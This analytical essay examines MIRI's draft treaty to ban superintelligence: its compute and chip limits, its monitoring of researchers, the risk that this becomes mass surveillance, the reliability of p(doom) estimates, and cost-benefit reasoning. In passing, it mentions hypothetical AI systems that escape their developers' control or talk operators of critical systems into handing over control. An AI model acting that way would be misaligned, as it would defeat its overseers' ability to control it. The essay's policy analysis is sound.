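People who think disaster is nearly certain want much more than a slowdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, one undetected project anywhere would be enough to cause it, so a ban would have to be global. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty to impose such a ban (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

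Their case does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares being right. They write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement, and that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They are therefore arguing from a modest probability to drastic measures, and their proposal shows how much monitoring people who accept that argument think they need.

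The treaty would limit how much computation can be used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. Smaller runs would need no permission.

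The ban would apply to models that are already ordinary. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation. People could keep using existing models but could not modify them on a large scale.

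To enforce the limit, governments would control chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would have to be in a facility declared to an international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Someone secretly using 16 would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but inspectors, cameras and electricity measurements would show what the chips were doing.

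Governments would first have to find the chips. The treaty proposal suggests using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians, informants and sting operations against smugglers. It describes data centres with 10,000 chips as fairly easy to find, but says groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, in case someone built a large cluster from loose chips. The draft does not require a register of every chip.

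### Watching researchers

Limiting chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The ban on prohibited topics also covers funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

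Under the part of the proposal that involves monitoring individuals, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring fields. They could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. If governments monitored all 70,000, they would be monitoring about one person in 120,000 worldwide.

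Such monitoring is not mass surveillance, but it differs from ordinary targeted surveillance because officials would choose people for their skills, without any evidence of wrongdoing. In a comparable arrangement after the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists money and peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. The MIRI treaty, by contrast, would stop many AI researchers from doing their current work. Its drafters also suggest incentives, but they warn that penalties may need to be severe.

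A government suspected of hiding a project would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Members could respond to persistent violators, including countries that never signed, with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres. The drafters accept that no government had the political will for such a treaty in late 2025. They suggest starting by sharing information about data centres and giving advance notice of large training runs.

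### How chip monitoring could become mass surveillance

Compute monitoring works because dangerous training currently takes a great many chips. If better algorithms reduce that number, a fixed limit on computation allows increasingly capable systems. To hold the risk constant, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller users.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 (10,000 ÷ 3⁶) after six years. The table follows this example, assuming that each run takes equally long and that chips stay at their 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each.

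| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $310 million | Fairly easily |
| 2 | 1,100 | $35 million | Unclear |
| 5 | 41 | $1.3 million | With difficulty |
| 6 | 14 | $430,000 | Below the treaty's limit of 16 |
| 8 | 1.5 | $48,000 | Below the treaty's limit of 16 |

At first, only large organisations could afford the training run, and inspectors could visit all of them. After eight years, the chips would cost about as much as a car, and inspectors could no longer detect dangerous training from a building's size or electricity bill. They would have to check what was running on privately owned computers, which would be mass surveillance if they had no idea which owners to suspect. Better chips would make this happen sooner, so the treaty also restricts chip design.

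The treaty's own limit would erode sooner than the table suggests. Sixteen H100s need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a ninth of that computation would produce an equally capable model, and the same 16 chips could train it in under three months. To restore the two-year delay, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to fewer than two. The draft lets its technical body lower the limit and mentions eight chips as a possibility.

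They acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They want a global ban, but this is a clear rejection of population-wide monitoring.

Their main answer is to restrict research, which in effect means that governments would watch thousands of researchers. The restriction is meant to keep dangerous training expensive, so that inspectors can go on watching data centres instead of the homes of billions of computer users. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it slowed progress until the hardware needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. The run in the example would still need about 3,300 chips after six years, and it would take 35 years for that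 number to fall to 16.

Another answer is to act early, because an early ban would probably involve less surveillance than a late one. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would require more invasive monitoring. Delay also means that there will be more chips in more places around the world.

Both answers depend on the research ban working for as long as the treaty lasts, potentially decades. The ban is harder to verify than the limit on chips, and the treaty's drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate the drafters cite, the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Another jump of that size would let a project that needed 100 chips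 run on about 14.

If that happened, governments would have to tolerate more risk, rely on better defences, or extend the monitoring to ordinary computers. The drafters think defences would not be enough, because some technologies favour the attacker. They also consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. A government that agreed with them on both points would be under strong pressure to extend the monitoring, despite the drafters' moral objection to it. The proposal does not ask for this extension, but there is a real danger that it could follow if the research ban failed.

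### Would it lead to a world state?

Some critics think fear of extinction will become a pretext for world government. Thiel, for example, has warned that a worldwide scheme for monitoring AI chips could end in totalitarianism. New Humanist points out that his warnings are easy to dismiss because he has invested in AI companies, including OpenAI and Palantir, and stands to lose from regulation. But his financial interest does not make him wrong. The MIRI treaty is a good test of the critics' charge because it is so far-reaching.

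The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each could veto decisions, and both would rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies. The international body would have no army or spies of its own. Other governments would keep their powers over everything except advanced AI and the chips it needs, so the treaty would not create a world state.

Within that field, however, two governments would have extraordinary authority over everyone else. They could decide who may train a model of moderate size in any member country, and non-members could face attack. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training, chips and research for thirty days without the council's prior approval. China would also help interview AI researchers from other countries, although a researcher's home government could supervise the interview. According to GZERO Media, Anthropic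 disclosed in 2026 that China had used its AI to surveil the country's Uyghur minority. People who fear surveillance have good reason to be uneasy about giving that government a list of the world's AI researchers.

Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse parts of the system, including the tracking of researchers, and propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. If it is many decades away or impossible, the treaty would create new powers over researchers without preventing any tyranny. Scher and colleagues also note that the American government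 already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people, but this precedent will hardly reassure anyone who objects to that surveillance.

New Humanist makes a more modest version of the charge, which doesn't depend on anyone plotting. Frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and the damage outlasts the fear. The essay recommends that legislatures debate AI laws in public, let people challenge them, limit their scope and make them reversible. The European Union's AI Act meets these standards fairly well, although it requires periodic reviews instead of setting a firm expiry date.

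The MIRI treaty has a more serious form of the same weakness. It is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but it leaves open exactly how anyone would decide when that is. It suggests waiting until a research field has had years of success in aligning AI systems and experts agree that its methods work. Governments may also want to solve problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. A ruler who wanted to keep the inspectors and the files on researchers could usually find a reason to say it was too soon.

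## Can estimates of p(doom) support coercive policy?

MIRI's draft treaty treats a 10% chance of extinction as enough to justify enforcing a ban worldwide. Some experts put the risk at 10% or higher, while others put it at 0.1%. Before using such estimates to justify coercion, a government would need to know what question the experts were answering and whether anyone can check their answers.

### The main estimates

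The most thorough attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and debate. Eighty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* states that the experts came from various fields relevant to existential risk, so only some specialised in AI.

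AI Impacts, a research project, uses a simpler method. It surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues, without having them debate each other. In 2023, 1,321 of them answered a version of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5%, the same as for the version that covered a hundred years, and a mean of 16.2%.

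AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median estimate had risen to 10%. According to the writer Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for a future in which AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

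AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which they estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, is one of the people behind it.

The table gives medians for the human groups.

| Who answered, and when | Method | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
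| 80 superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament with debate | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Survey with 1,580 respondents | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Survey, assuming slow AI progress | AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
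| Expert panel, 2026 | Survey, assuming rapid AI progress | AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | Automated forecasts | AI killing about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Personal statement | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

Others have given much higher estimates than Hubinger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

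### How the question changes the answer

The 10% figures here are estimates of different outcomes. The one from the researchers' survey includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The one from the expert panel includes outcomes in which 90% of humanity is still alive, and it assumes rapid progress. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies soon. If that risk continued at 10% a decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' median. The risk might not continue at that rate, since most of the danger could come in one short period, but his estimate is still much further from theirs than the table makes it look.

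The same expert panel gave much higher estimates for later deadlines. Assuming slow progress, the median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 therefore multiplied the median estimate by 25 under slow progress and by 10 under rapid progress.

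The size of the disaster matters even more. The median expert on that panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also used a low threshold. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the study. They gave 18 of them a chance above 10% of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nothing changed. Such outcomes included a million deaths, which is about 0.012% of humanity, or a financial loss of $100 billion. A newspaper could accurately report this as "experts see more than a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030", but most readers would probably think of extinction.

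Even the format of an answer can change it enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it told people from the same sample that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000 and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a post by the blogger titotal, attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers one has just seen. Percentages may draw people towards answers above 1%, while comparisons with lightning strikes and lotteries may draw them towards odds of one in millions. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, though the respondents were members of the public,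 and specialists' estimates may be steadier.

### Where could a reliable probability come from?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) had become a common topic in political debate. In a new preface, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

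They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. The most familiar way is to use past cases, as insurers do. Forecasters call the set of cases they choose a reference class, and the choice is always partly a matter of judgment. For car accidents, a different choice might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

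People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or be able to control it, so a forecaster who chooses among them relies on the intuition that a reference class was supposed to replace.

Even a large dataset may not produce a reliable estimate. Titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls followed a regular mathematical pattern. Extending that pattern from the largest recorded attacks to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward curve in the pattern could make the estimate a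 thousand times lower. Titotal advises against taking the number seriously.

Scientists can sometimes estimate a risk without past cases if they have a good theory. They have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one of that size hits Earth. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rely on shaky assumptions and do not address whether people would lose control of the system.

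That leaves personal judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%. Among superforecasters, a quarter gave more than 1% and a quarter gave answers too close to zero to read off the published graph. After months of trying to persuade each other, an AI expert at the top of the experts' middle half and a superforecaster at the bottom of the superforecasters' middle half still differed at least a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or might leave humanity alone because it wanted resources in space.

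The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). In a recent book she argues that the estimates vary widely "because we are clueless", though she still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer the superforecasters' estimates, on the grounds that trained forecasters tend to do better than specialists in a subject.

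Professional forecasters have replied that people have to think about unprecedented events somehow, and that numbers are better for this than words. "Negligible" and "a real possibility" mean different things to different people. Putting beliefs into numbers can also reveal that they are inconsistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help attackers shut down the American power grid, and thinks such an attack would raise the risk to one in a thousand. The possibility of an attack would then contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their estimate of the total risk, so they would have to revise at least one of the three numbers.

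Forecasts can also work well for events with few close precedents. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for making forecasts, but people forecasting extinction by AI lack three advantages that the Metaculus forecasters had. Wars between neighbours are common in history, troops were visibly massing, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

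### Can a track record show whom to believe?

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still defend it by pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Suppose forecasters F and G each answer many questions, and the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

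Their answer is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

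The Brier figure is easy to check. Call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, G's expected score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, most of which have p above ε, G's disadvantage is

> ε³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00000033 per question

Scores also vary by luck, and for F the variance is about 0.039 per question. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so the luck of both adds to the noise. A 95% chance of the right ranking requires the disadvantage to be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

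> 2 × 0.039 × 1.645² ÷ (ε³ ÷ 3)² ≈ 1.9 trillion questions

The derivation is correct, but the paper's figure for the logarithmic score leaves out constant factors. With those included, the same method gives about two billion, twenty times the paper's figure.

But these numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters face different questions. If F and G answer the same ones, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores is then only about ε⁴ ÷ 3, and the number needed falls to

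> 1.645² × (ε⁴ ÷ 3) ÷ (ε³ ÷ 3)² ≈ 8 ÷ ε² ≈ 80,000 questions

With the logarithmic score, it is about 110,000. Even this overstates the difficulty, because F and G would disagree on only about 800 questions in a set of 80,000, and the rest wouldn't help to distinguish them. An organiser who knew which events were very unlikely could ask only about those. That would make the task more realistic, though the calculation is rough because only about four of the 800 events would happen.

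An even simpler test is to look at all the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If there are 300 such events, all independent, and the forecasts are accurate, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Seeing none happen would therefore be evidence that the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they write that a systematic overestimate of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

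Their objection still has force for much smaller probabilities. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000, the organiser would need about 80,000 questions about events even less likely than that. More importantly, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, a good record on ordinary rare events, such as earthquakes or upsets in sport, may not carry over to AI. Years of accurate election forecasts would not, on their own, make someone's prediction of an alien landing believable. Adding more questions to a tournament would not solve this problem.

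The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to address AI catastrophe more directly. Its smallest disasters include a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds. People can observe disasters of this size and, as Harford says, may learn something from them about larger risks. A forecaster who repeatedly misjudged AI accidents would deserve less trust on AI catastrophes. However, a good record on accidents would not show that the forecaster could predict extinction, for the same reason that data on thousands of terrorist attacks don't.

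As another solution, the XPT rewarded forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. This avoids having to wait until 2100, and researchers had found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid policies. But if there is hardly any evidence, the safest way to predict others' forecasts may be to repeat the last published median, so the forecasts could converge without getting more accurate.

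### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of p(doom) are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to think it might do so for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can become a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about existential risk. Participants in the XPT could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, which suggests that their answers depended heavily on what they already believed.

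Some evidence supports this suspicion. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, three times the mean in the 2023 survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. But the effect of selection is hard to separate from the effect of knowledge, because if AI were dangerous, the people who had studied it longest might be the most worried.

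Scoring rules can push estimates upwards too. With the logarithmic score, someone who gives a zero chance to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred does better to lean towards the higher number. Titotal describes a similar mistake that people make out of modesty. A hypothetical friend who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%, although the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

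Modesty is a poor reason to give a high estimate, but the friend can correct his using the geological record. No such record exists for superintelligence, so nobody can say that 5% is 700 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there are also reasons why people might underestimate the risk. They leave these out because those who want to restrict freedom rely on high estimates, so the high estimates are the ones that need defending.

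Agreement between language models and people should not much reassure or alarm anyone either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that posed the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in the title matches the median of the researchers' latest survey. But language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about p(doom), so their answers are hardly 241 independent estimates.

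### Who has to justify the number?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a state that restricts people's freedom must give reasons those people can examine, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. If a policy burdens people who want to use or publish AI models, officials must be able to explain why a speculative danger outweighs those burdens. They don't need to be certain of the danger to do this. For example, officials could explain an asteroid warning even if an impact was uncertain, because the public could inspect the observations and the physics.

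One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is also a problem for the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know this. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

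I think the reader is right about the claim and wrong to treat the two sides as equal.

Narayanan and Kapoor have no better evidence for their prediction than the forecasters have for theirs. But a government owes people more justification for watching them than for leaving them alone. How much it owes should depend on the measure. Asking a few companies to test their products requires much less justification than mass surveillance.

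Another reply is that refusing to name a number still implies one. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, at a cost that society considers as bad as a million deaths. It breaks even when the risk is

> 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8.3 billion) ≈ 0.12%

A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the risk were below the break-even point, which is a fair objection to the view that ignoring the estimates is neutral. But the refusal implies only an upper limit on the government's estimate of the risk, and only if the government accepts the rest of the calculation. It may doubt that the measure works. If surveillance removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even point would rise to 12%, above nearly every group median in the table. The government may also think it has no right to impose the measure at all.

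People who estimate p(doom) also rarely make clear what they assume governments will do. Another reader of the essay compares AI with asteroids. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the chance of extinction near zero, but we would still need to deflect the asteroids. A forecaster's p(doom) may likewise be low because they expect governments to step in. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. It would be circular to cite their forecasts as proof that rules are unnecessary.

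Williams's high estimate of 70% assumes no regulation and no slowdown, so it does not describe the risk that would remain with ordinary safeguards in place, which is the only risk that mass surveillance could reduce further. To support a coercive measure, a forecaster would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe both with and without it. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* made a similar comparison for practical safeguards. With those safeguards in place, the number of risks to which they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. This suggests they thought moderate measures would help a good deal, but it does not show whether surveillance would help, and their judgments are as subjective as any others.

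### When one pessimistic model sets the average

People who are unsure how dangerous AI is often combine several views into one number. Suppose someone has 90% confidence in a model of the world in which the risk of extinction is one in a million, and 10% confidence in a model in which it is 10%. The average is

> 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

or 1%. Neither model gives that answer. The pessimistic model supplies more than 99.99% of the total, and the median is still one in a million. Surveys have a similar feature. The mean in the 2023 survey of researchers was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

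The average is still the right number for judging a measure that cannot wait and that works equally well and costs the same whichever model is true. The expected benefit of such a measure is proportional to the average. For example, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk in both models would save about 8.3 million expected lives, whereas using the median would give only 830. Similarly, someone who is 90% sure that a mushroom is harmless should not eat it just because the median estimate of its toxicity is zero.

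This average is only as reliable as the 10% confidence in the pessimistic model. If that confidence should be 1%, the average falls to 0.1%, and there may be no evidence that could settle which figure is right. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* gives an extreme example. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the chance that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, so he spreads his confidence evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. His median is 1 in 10⁵⁰, but the journalist correctly calculates the average and reports that the cosmologist sees a 1 in 230 chance of doom.

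About nine-tenths of that average comes from the top slice, between 10% and 100%. The average also depends on the range the cosmologist happened to choose. If he had spread his confidence over only ten orders of magnitude, it would have been 1 in 23. A reader of the essay objects that the fault lies in the cosmologist's starting assumptions, not in taking an average. That seems right, but it does not help a government much, because people cannot agree on the starting assumptions for AI.

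Some models divide the route to catastrophe into separate steps, all of which have to happen. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, uses six steps. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The essay argues that such averages are misleading because a low probability at any step makes the whole risk low, so most combinations of plausible answers produce a small number. Its preferred estimate is 1.6%, and it finds that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

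That result depends on assuming the steps are largely independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. As titotal points out, Silver probably went wrong by ignoring how the stages were connected. A candidate who has survived three stages is likely to survive the rest. The steps towards an AI catastrophe could be connected too, since a system able to escape its developers' control might also be good at gaining power.

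Even if 1.6% is too low, the essay usefully recommends spending more to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. An average doesn't show how much we could gain from this research. In the example with two models, better evidence would eventually move the estimate towards either 10% or one in a million, and each would call for a very different policy. Waiting for that evidence makes sense if a measure is hard to undo and the danger is not immediate, but it makes less sense for cheap safeguards that a government could later withdraw.

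Averages are most misleading for mass surveillance when its effectiveness depends on which model is true. Suppose that in the optimistic model the only danger comes from human plotters, and surveillance would halve it. In the pessimistic model the danger comes from an AI system that escapes its developers, and surveillance would do nothing. An official might multiply the average risk, 1%, by the average effectiveness, 45%, and conclude that surveillance would lower the risk of extinction by 0.45 percentage points. The correct calculation takes each model separately:

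> 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0 × 0.1 = 0.00000045

The official's answer is 10,000 times too high.

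## How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify?

Governments weigh lives against money whenever they set a speed limit or regulate a chemical. They can assess catastrophes the same way, without taking a view about the far future, by counting only people now alive, giving each life a finite value, and approving a measure if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Economists and philosophers who have done this for AI and other dangers mostly conclude that governments spend far too little on prevention. But they assessed vaccines and safety research, and their results apply to mass surveillance only if someone can put a value on the harm of being watched.

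### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk, so it does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

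Researchers find the figure by asking people, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

The mathematician Timothy Gowers did a simpler calculation that leaves out money. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematical research on AI safety, which Gowers agreed to advise. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of the risk, such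 as a fall from 10% to 9.99%, the answer is about 830,000.

At the dollar value Americans put on a life, eight million lives are worth about $80 trillion. A research institute costs a tiny fraction of that, so it would be worth funding even if the true reduction in risk were thousands of times smaller. Gowers offers no evidence for the 0.1% figure, and says he is far too uncertain about the risk to push any particular position on it.

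### How much should governments spend?

Shulman and Thornley ask what the American government should pay to protect its own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

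They propose spending up to $400 billion over a decade on vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect this to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a population of 330 million and their lowest value for a life, the benefit to Americans is

> 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ≈ $1.3 trillion

The 5/9 is the share of the world's population that would die. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still easily exceeds the cost. Under assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

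The figure of 0.1 points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of today's world, all consistent with what we know, and claiming that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but nobody could check it. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. On the more favourable assumptions, 0.025 points would be enough.

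Hardly anything on Shulman and Thornley's list involves watching people. The nearest thing to surveillance is a network that would test rivers and sewage for dangerous pathogens, which would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. They favour cost-benefit analysis partly because voters could accept the results, since people would rarely have to pay much more than their own safety is worth to them. Giving overwhelming weight to future generations could require far greater sacrifices.

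The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual output per person.

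How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

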